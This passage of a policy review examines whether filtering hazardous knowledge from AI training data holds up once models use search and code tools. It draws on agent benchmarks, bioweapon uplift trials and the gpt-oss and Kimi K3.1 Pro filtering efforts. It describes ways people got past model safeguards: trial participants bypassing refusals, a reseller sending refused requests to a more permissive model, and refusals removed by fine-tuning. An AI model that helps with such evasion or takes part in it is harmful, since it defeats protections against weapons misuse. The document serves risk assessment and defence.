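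An agent can succeed at a research task by finding a published answer, combining several sources, or producing something that no document contains. If a user asks about honeybees, for example, the agent might find the one study that reports which flower colour the bees in a certain meadow preferred, combine studies of twenty meadows to work out why the preference varies, or design a seed mix for a meadow nobody has studied. To recover a removed fact, an agent needs only the first ability if someone has published the fact in plain words, the second if the knowledge is scattered across many sources, and the third if nobody has published it. Evaluations often mix these abilities in one score.

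### Two early chemistry agents

Coscientist and ChemCrow let OpenAI's GPT-4 look up information and act on it. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* introduced Coscientist in the journal *Nature* in December 2023. According to *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023), the agent could search the web, read documents and run code, and it planned and carried out experiments, including two standard reactions for joining carbon atoms. It searched for published information about the reactions, read technical documents about the laboratory equipment, and used code to do calculations and send instructions to the machines.

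*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, an agent that gave GPT-4 more specialised tools, 18 in all, designed by experts. Some searched the web and the scientific literature, others supplied the properties of molecules or worked out reactions, and one connected to a robotic laboratory. ChemCrow planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. It also guided the discovery of a new chromophore, a molecule that gives a substance its colour. GPT-4 struggled with chemistry problems on its own, so the tools made up for gaps in its knowledge and abilities.

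The Coscientist and ChemCrow teams both discussed misuse. An early version of the Coscientist paper proposed measures to prevent it. The preprint *ChemCrow* (2023) said the agent could assist expert chemists while "lowering the entry barrier for non-experts". Its 14 example tasks included safety controls. A review, *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), describes ChemCrow's safety tools as a response to the risk of misuse. But anyone who builds an agent around an open-weight model can leave such tools out.

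### Finding a document

Researchers can measure what tools add by testing the same model with and without them. Meta did this before releasing the Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM with three other open-weight models on LitQA2, a set of biology questions that typically require a specific scientific paper to answer. The models answered first from memory and then with a search tool that covered every paper the questions were based on. Meta writes that the search tool "dramatically lifts performance". Meta also used tests of laboratory procedures and DNA sequences from the same collection as LitQA2. Every model scored below human experts on these tests, even when it could run code to analyse the sequences.

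With the search tool, CWM did about as well on LitQA2 as Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model. CWM seems to have less biology knowledge, since it scored 78.1% on the WMDP biology questions without the search tool and Qwen3-Coder scored 83.2%. Meta warned that good tools can hide differences between models. This makes models harder to compare, and it is a much bigger problem for a developer who has deliberately created such a difference by removing knowledge. But five points is a small gap, and nobody has tested whether a search tool could hide the larger one that filtering created in O'Brien and colleagues' models.

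Meta's search tool also made the task easier than real research, because the right paper was always in its collection. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, tested leading models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on more than 1,900 biology research tasks. They ran the models with and without tools, mainly web search and code. The effect depended heavily on where the information was:

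| What the task required | Result with tools |
|---|---|
| A fact from a research paper, patent or clinical trial | Large improvement |
| Information from a paper's supplementary files | Some improvement, but well below the results for the main text |
| A figure in a paper that the model had to find | Still weak |
| A record in a specialised database | Among the hardest tasks, even with tools |
| Work on a DNA sequence supplied with the question | Large improvement, probably from running code |
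| Work on a DNA sequence that the model had to retrieve | Very poor |

Laurent and colleagues tested agents with questions about 101 figures, each in three versions that supplied the figure, the whole paper, or neither. The models were very good at reading a figure they were given, but scores fell when they had to locate it in the paper, and fell again when they had to find the paper too. The researchers concluded that better reasoning alone would not have solved the problem, because the models needed to get better at searching for documents and navigating them.

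The questions about papers are fairly close to a test of removed knowledge. Laurent and colleagues told the experts writing the questions to make sure that only the source paper could supply the answer. A model without tools could therefore answer only if it remembered that paper, and many of the facts were obscure enough that it probably did not. Search often filled such gaps. If a developer removed one obscure finding from a model but left its related knowledge intact, an agent could presumably recover the finding in the same way.

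The gains on DNA sequences are less relevant. Language models often make mistakes when they copy or count letters in a long string, and a short program does not. Laurent and colleagues called tools a "great equalizer" on these tasks because the models' scores were much closer together with tools than without them. The tools prevented these mistakes rather than supplying missing knowledge, so a large gain from tools does not always mean that the agent learned something.

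The weak results suggest that removal might last longer for details found only in databases, supplementary files or figures than for facts stated in ordinary text. But developers should not rely on this for long, because all three named models have since been overtaken and agents have been improving quickly at search.

### Combining several documents

Because each of those questions had only one source, they could not test whether a model can combine findings from several papers. Another part of *LABBench2* tests one skill this requires, which is recognising unsuitable studies. Laurent and colleagues collected 150 cases in which medical experts had excluded a study from a review of the evidence, and asked the models to explain why. An agent without this skill will combine good and bad evidence without noticing. But each case concerns a single study, so a model could do well and still fail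 to reconcile the findings of twenty studies.

Some agents read enough to combine sources. *Speak to a Protein* describes Kosmos, a system that works for hours on a single task, reading thousands of papers and running tens of thousands of lines of analysis code. These figures don't measure accuracy, and the same paper still calls fully autonomous scientific discovery a grand challenge. The search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus measures accuracy on questions that need several pieces of evidence, but its answers are short and easy to check, unlike a technical plan with many parts that depend on one another.

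Independent evaluators have tested agents on longer tasks. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours talking with the models and were impressed by how well they reconciled conflicting papers. This expert impression is relevant evidence, but it does not measure the models' performance.

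SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 two sets of agentic tasks. The first set was computational work, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 beat the median human expert on this set, though it sometimes failed for trivial reasons, such as incorrect indentation in a Python script. The second set was nine protein design tasks, for which the agent could use web search, code and specialised biology models. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models on the tasks it attempted, but it refused so many that SecureBio could not conclude much.

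SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a test in which an agent reads a scientific paper about an AI tool for biology and tries to rebuild the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions averaged 82% of the performance reported in the original papers, which matched or slightly exceeded the results of every other model tested. Papers usually leave out some of the details needed to repeat the work, so the agent probably had to fill gaps from its own knowledge or by trial and error. This supports GovAI's concern that language models can help people undo the filtering of biology models. The test does not cover search, because the agent is given the paper.

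It is also hard to tell how much of this success came from the tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. On the one covering biology that only a handful of specialists know, it scored about 68% even without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as a coding agent. A model that knows this much can recognise a useful paper, notice a missing step and supply it from memory. SecureBio gave competing models the same tools on the agentic tasks of the GPT-5.5 assessment, which ranks them fairly but does not separate what the tools contributed from what each model already knew.

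### Producing something new

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* stated that language models could not yet do science autonomously at an expert level. Seven months later, SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 included a small sign of progress. An expert described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real but unpublished study, which it could not have found by searching. However, two competent biologists given the same samples might also propose similar experiments, and someone would still have to run the experiments to get the results.

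OpenAI published a more substantial result on November 24, 2026. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually requires specialised biology models. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 worked from the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins to design small proteins, each meant to bind to one of the targets. For one target, it first proposed how its design and the target might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction.

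Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences for the designs and chose which candidates to test. The company Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, breaks the results down by target. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, so the method worked much better on some targets than on others.

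For comparison, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound the target. This task was easier because the original antibodies provided working examples.

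OpenAI also ran tests entirely on computers, in which its models often did better than specialised ones:

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required part | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a required overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule fits into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

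GPT-6.2 was slightly worse than RFdiffusion at the first task, and OpenAI has not released the internal model that beat it. Results that no laboratory has checked also call for caution. In 2025, OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* said that computer-only tests of protein models "are often of limited value", because a better score may not make a model more useful in practice. That project used GPT-4b micro, a model OpenAI had trained specially on protein data. OpenAI has since obtained useful designs from general-purpose models.

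This weakens the case for filtering specialised models. If a general-purpose model can do some of the same work with reasoning and code, a user may not need to retrain a filtered protein model. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the models seem to draw on "math, physics, chemistry, and biological knowledge". A filter for hazardous biology would leave the mathematics, the physics and most of the chemistry in place.

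But the experiment does not show that reasoning can replace missing knowledge. OpenAI did not report removing protein science from GPT-6, whose training data presumably included a great deal of it, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the benchmark scores may reflect memorised answers. The models were also weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, one of the main things specialised models do. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 replaced one specialised step, while specialised models still did others, including picking the candidates. The specialised models therefore contributed to the 10.9% result, but OpenAI's figures do not show how much.

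About nine in ten of the tested designs failed, and OpenAI needed a laboratory to find out which ones. This fits the objection, raised against the first-principles argument, that reasoning can't replace evidence. A model may be able to narrow millions of possibilities to a few hundred, but someone still has to make and test them. Besides binding to its target, a useful drug has to be stable, avoid binding to the wrong things, have the intended effect and be safe, and none of these experiments tested all of that.

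The evidence is therefore strongest for finding information, where researchers have tested the same models with and without tools. The evidence for combining information is mostly expert impressions and results from tasks where memory and tools both help. The evidence for producing new information is successful designs from models that had extensive knowledge of the field.

### The experiment that nobody has published

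The agents in these evaluations already knew the basics of the subjects they searched. Someone who knows nothing about bees might not know to search for "forager", that a famous study was later corrected, or that two papers disagree because they counted different things. We can't tell from the existing evidence how much that kind of ignorance would limit a filtered model.

The evaluations were also meant mostly to measure how dangerous a particular model is, and they provide limited evidence even of that. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that such tests make AI-assisted biological attacks seem plausible but do not strongly show that language models could enable an amateur to carry one out. A test of knowledge removal has the narrower purpose of measuring how much difference the removal makes once the model has tools.

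To answer this question, a developer would train two models at the scale of today's leading systems, identical except that one never saw material on a chosen subject. The subject could be harmless, such as beekeeping, as long as it had enough technical depth. Both models would get the same training in following instructions and using tools. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained had otherwise identical unfiltered counterparts, but the filtered models could not work as agents.

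Let $U_0$ and $F_0$ be the scores of the unfiltered and filtered models from memory, and $U_T$ and $F_T$ their scores with tools. The share of the gap that tools close is

$$r = 1 - \frac{U_T - F_T}{U_0 - F_0}.$$

Suppose the unfiltered model scores 80 from memory and 90 with tools, while the filtered model scores 30 from memory. If tools raise the filtered model to 85, then $r = 1 - 5/50 = 0.9$, and filtering has lost most of its effect. If they raise it only to 50, then $r = 1 - 40/50 = 0.2$, and four-fifths of the gap remains. The filtered model still gains 20 points from tools, twice as much as the unfiltered model. Someone who tested only the filtered model might see that gain and wrongly conclude that tools had undone the filtering.

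The same formula applies to unlearned models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, tools closed about 98% of the gap for the 8-billion-parameter model on famous people, but only about 52% for the 4-billion-parameter model on the Harry Potter books. Those models had lost facts about particular people and stories rather than a whole field, so the figures are a poor guide to what filtering would achieve.

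The tasks would have to test finding, combining and producing separately, because $r$ could be close to 1 for the first and much lower for the others. If tools make a task so easy that both models score nearly 100, $r$ will be close to 1 regardless of how the models would compare on a harder task. Researchers could use a fixed collection of documents, as AUBench did, but they would have to confirm that it contained the necessary information. They should also run both models with the documents supplied, to separate trouble with searching from trouble with understanding, and record how long each agent takes. If a filtered model needs 200 searches instead of 20, filtering has made it less capable, but an attacker with an open-weight model could let it run for as long as it needed.

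The main obstacle is cost, because very few organisations could afford to train a second frontier model just for comparison. Training a series of pairs of smaller models would be cheaper, and researchers could check whether $r$ rises with model size. This would work only if the smallest models were already competent agents, since otherwise a low $r$ could mean that they were bad at searching.

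## Trials of whether AI helps people beyond what the internet gives them

An agent's test scores don't show how much it would help someone who already has a search engine. If people with only the internet do as well as people who also have an AI system, the knowledge in the model's weights adds little, and removing it would make little difference. O'Brien and colleagues' footnote about search relied on this idea. If people with AI do better, the reason matters, because removing knowledge affects some kinds of help more than others.

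A model can give a beginner beekeeper knowledge, such as when colonies tend to swarm. It can also give guidance, such as suggesting from a photograph of a comb that the queen has stopped laying. Or it can provide labour, such as turning forty guides into a calendar. A model trained without texts on bees would lack the knowledge and probably couldn't give much of the guidance, since it wouldn't know what a healthy comb looks like. It could still do most of the labour, because it can summarise guides it never saw in training.

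### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually divide participants at random into two groups. The control group can use the internet, while the treatment group can use the internet and an AI system. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and motivation, apart from chance differences, so a large gap in the results probably comes from the AI. Experts then score the work without knowing which group produced it. If $\bar{S}$ is a group's average score, then

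$$\text{uplift} = \bar{S}_{\text{internet and AI}} - \bar{S}_{\text{internet}}.$$

The effect can be negative, for instance if a model misleads people who would have found the right answer themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which does not always occur in trials.

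Keeping AI away from the control group is getting harder. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that search engines now have AI built in and that participants may use a chatbot at home. Both make the two groups more alike, so a trial could underestimate the uplift.

### Written plans

The first randomised trials, published in early 2024, found no clear effect. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with an AI model as well. Experts found little difference in how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the *p*-value as 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

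OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a 10-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023, so they provide almost no evidence about current ones.

Anthropic's trials in 2025 produced a larger effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. According to the system card, a report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, people who could use the model without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high on average as people with only the internet. They also made far fewer critical errors. The groups in such trials often had only eight to ten people, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

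More recent results suggest that specialists benefit too. Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists in a 2026 trial scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. However, the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

We found only one chemistry trial, a study by Gupta and colleagues from Amazon and Nemesys Insights that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recruited about 530 people with limited training in the relevant field, which for chemistry meant at least one college course but no degree. Some participants planned with the internet alone, and some used an unreleased AI model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.

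The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science in the plans, but its improvement to the practical, non-scientific parts of revised plans came close to the threshold.

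In chemistry, participants with only the internet wrote plans about as scientifically sound as those of participants with the model, even though experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of chemistry cases, compared with 19% in biology. Someone who had tested only the model's answers would probably have expected a large uplift in chemistry. However, the standard was strict and each group had only about 45 people per field, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

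### Novices answering hard biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, using questions with correct answers instead of open-ended plans. The study came mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. The other 47 could program, and each typically completed one longer task under one condition. Those with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

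After statistical adjustment, novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and other papers have repeated the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}/(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{p_{\text{internet}}/(1-p_{\text{internet}})}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so there is little doubt that AI helped, though most of the novices' answers were still wrong.

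The size of the benefit varied widely between tasks. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices, internet and AI | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| A coding task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – |
| A long virology task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

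Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The task in the last row bears most directly on removal. The researchers gave every participant the main paper they needed, and AI provided no measurable benefit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem, which would support the view that a model adds little once a person has the right document. But this part of the study had other faults. The researchers accidentally left out a section of the instructions, the AI models did not receive the paper, and some models refused to help.

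Elsewhere, much of the benefit probably came from knowledge in the weights. The models usually did better alone than novices did with their help. On molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. When a model would have answered a question correctly without the novices, they cannot have contributed much to the answer. A filtered model would presumably have helped them less with such questions, though it might have made up some of the difference by searching. Participants also had Gemini Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, and the study does not separate what Deep Research found from what the models already knew.

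Refusals offered little protection, since almost 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. This is one of the better arguments for removing knowledge from a model instead of training it to withhold that knowledge.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

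The participants worked alone on five tasks, which included measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no teacher, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

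The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people less likely to succeed. However, the trial could also have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

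Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. The model estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference or even slightly reduced success, but a threefold improvement was unlikely. The paper says the result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect.

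AI seemed most useful for growing cells. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even if they didn't finish it. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

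The models were less helpful for assembling DNA, because they frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. They became less convinced during the trial that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

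Other laboratory results are mixed. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work, but the pilot was too small to settle much. The UK AI Security Institute was more concerned by its own findings, which Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for one virology task as the internet alone did. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but that finding, as stated, includes no comparison with people who had only the internet.

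Current models are more capable than those used in any of these trials. They make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and can check their work by running code, so repeating the Active Site trial today might well produce a larger effect.

### Why laboratory results can differ from written ones

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and not from text. An experienced beekeeper can hear that a colony is agitated but might struggle to describe the sound to a beginner. Anthropic uses the term for both skills that are hard to put into words and tips that nobody has bothered to write down. Laboratory work may need much more tacit knowledge than a written plan, which needs little.

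The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument that tacit knowledge is important to weapons in their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. American weapons designers told them in interviews that the work depended on judgement, which newcomers learned from experienced colleagues over years. The history of nuclear programmes also suggested that documents were not enough. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from spies, and some British scientists had helped build it, yet both countries took longer to develop their first bomb than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, even if the documents survived.

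The Nth Country Experiment suggests that people can get surprisingly far without such teachers. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public information, and they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They were fairly similar to a filtered model with a search tool, since they knew general physics but not the secrets. However, they had doctorates, never had to build anything, and could describe an experiment to experienced staff, who would tell them how it would have turned out.

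If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model's written advice will help people little beyond what the internet does, and removing knowledge from the model won't add much protection. The Active Site trial only partly supports the idea that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI, and it was also the task where AI seemed to help most. In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well, with or without Claude, though the procedures were basic.

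Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian terrorist who carried out difficult chemical work to make an explosive, and argue that language models can put the important parts of such work into words. To show this, they questioned three models from 2024 about a virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. But they had no control group, and they were experts who could recognise good advice. The Active Site participants often couldn't, and accurate guidance in a test conversation does not solve that problem.

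Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than in a written test. An expert grading a plan may give it seven out of ten even if one step is wrong, but that step can ruin the experiment. An experienced biologist might notice the error before starting, while a novice could spend a week discovering that the experiment had failed and still not know why. This would explain much of the gap between written and laboratory results even if every necessary skill could be written down.

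### What a trial of removal would need

Every trial so far has compared a model whose knowledge had not been removed with no model at all, so it measures the effect of removal only indirectly. A developer considering filtering needs to know how much less a filtered model would help. Measuring that requires three groups: people with the internet alone, people who also have a filtered model, and people who also have an otherwise identical unfiltered model. If their average scores were 20, 40 and 50, the unfiltered model would raise scores by 30 points and the filtered one by 20, so filtering would remove a third of the benefit.

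No trial of this kind has been found as of December 2026, though Amazon used an uplift trial to test another safeguard. After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further on the kinds of requests that had helped participants and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. This result would not apply to an open-weight release, because users could train away the refusals, but a developer could test filtering training data in the same way.

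Recruiting enough participants would be a serious obstacle. The difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model is probably smaller than the difference between an unfiltered model and no model, and the sample size a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it is meant to detect. If 75 people per group are enough to detect the full uplift, detecting half of it takes about 300 per group. Active Site had about 75 per group for eight weeks, and even that was too few. Computer-based tasks would cost less, and the Scale AI and SecureBio study suggests that they would make the effect easier to detect.

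### People who already know the field

The trials mostly recruited novices, but experts might misuse a model too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases from that year in which people used Claude for biology that could also support weapons development. The users were all working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), said that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Some of the scientists had evaded restrictions on which countries can use Claude, which Koblentz thought could be a sign of secrecy or simply of researchers wanting the best tools available.

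In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about designing studies, analysing data and writing up results. Anthropic judged the help "primarily clerical", partly because its safeguards had limited the researcher to weaker models. In another, a user used Claude Opus 5, a more capable model, to write an entire grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design.

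Removal would probably hinder people like these less than it would hinder novices. They can give a model the right papers, correct it when it misunderstands a term and spot a bad suggestion. They also have the laboratory skills that the Active Site participants had to learn from scratch. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than basic competence. Much of this help is labour, which a filtered model could still provide.

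A model trained without material on a field would presumably write a worse grant application than one trained with it, even if both were given the relevant papers. Anthropic's trial with PhD-level biologists also suggests that AI can give experts more than clerical help. There appears to be no laboratory trial with experienced biologists, so there is no good estimate of how much AI speeds up their lab work, or of how much any speedup depends on what the model learned in training.

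The scientists also had other models to choose from. In one of the five cases, a company that resold access to Claude built a system that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude refused them. The same system could just as easily have worked around a gap in Claude's knowledge.

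## Two open-weight releases with filtered training data

OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have both released the weights of large models trained on filtered data. OpenAI removed weapons-related material from the training data for gpt-oss (August 2025), and Moonshot removed hacking material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026). O'Brien has since warned open-weight developers that filtering alone is not enough, and Anthropic, whose models are closed, chose not to rely on it. The two releases give some idea of what filtering achieves in models that people use, although neither company ran an experiment as well controlled as the one by O'Brien and colleagues.

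### How dangerous could gpt-oss become?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters on the training data for gpt-oss. These filters target material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

Because users can retrain an open-weight model, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before the release. They wanted to know what a skilled attacker could turn it into with a computing budget of a million dollars or more. Their version no longer refused harmful requests and was as capable in biology as they could make it.

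In Wallace and colleagues' four main biology tests, the retrained model had to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, work out why an experiment had failed, show tacit knowledge, and answer written questions about biological threats. Most questions were harmless proxies for dangerous ones. For one test, biologists with doctorates wrote down protocols that they had used and that nobody could find online. SecureBio ran four more tests. The model could browse the web, but the researchers blocked some sites where it might have found the answers.

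OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was presumably below the threshold too.

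The retrained model beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test and did worse on OpenAI's other three. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not advance it significantly.

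Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models, so gpt-oss's lead over them was probably exaggerated, which supports their conclusion. But that conclusion only covers how much one release added to the models already available in August 2025. They warned that a series of releases could each look harmless by this standard and still add up to a dangerous level of capability.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. So the filtered model gained from web access, as the experiments with unlearned models would suggest. But Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to put through the same tests, so they couldn't measure how large the filter's effect was or how much of it browsing undid.

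### What halving the biology data showed

Wallace and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of filtering when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved in this way. The two models did about equally well on general tests. If the missing data mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but it did about as well. Some have called this a negative result for data filtering, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

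The comparison is a test of halving the data, which is very different from removing a subject. Suppose a fact appears in $n$ documents and a developer discards half of all documents at random. The chance that at least one copy survives is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

or about 97% for a fact that appears in five documents. The model will see most facts less often, but that may not matter much. On the logarithmic pattern that Gaber and colleagues found, going from 1,000 appearances to 500 costs no more accuracy than going from two to one. A topic filter that works well removes all the copies.

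The weapons filters aimed to remove whole topics, but Wallace and colleagues did not compare gpt-oss with a version trained without them. The two models also differed in other ways, so a small loss from the halving could have gone unnoticed.

Wallace and colleagues also found the result encouraging in one respect, because if halving the biology data made little difference, an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology data might not gain much either. They were less confident about the documents that the weapons filters had removed. They said putting those documents back might make the model more capable, because "many harmful capabilities come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning", but they had not tried it.

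### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts

Moonshot AI published the comparison that OpenAI's study lacked, though for hacking instead of biology. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, mostly reinforcement learning on practice tasks. According to Maier's summary of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at attacking software as this training grew. The company traced the skill to security-related content in the training documents and security tasks among the practice tasks. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

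Moonshot then ran an internal test in which an agent tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The agent receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
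|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts took away 9.5 of them:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17.$$

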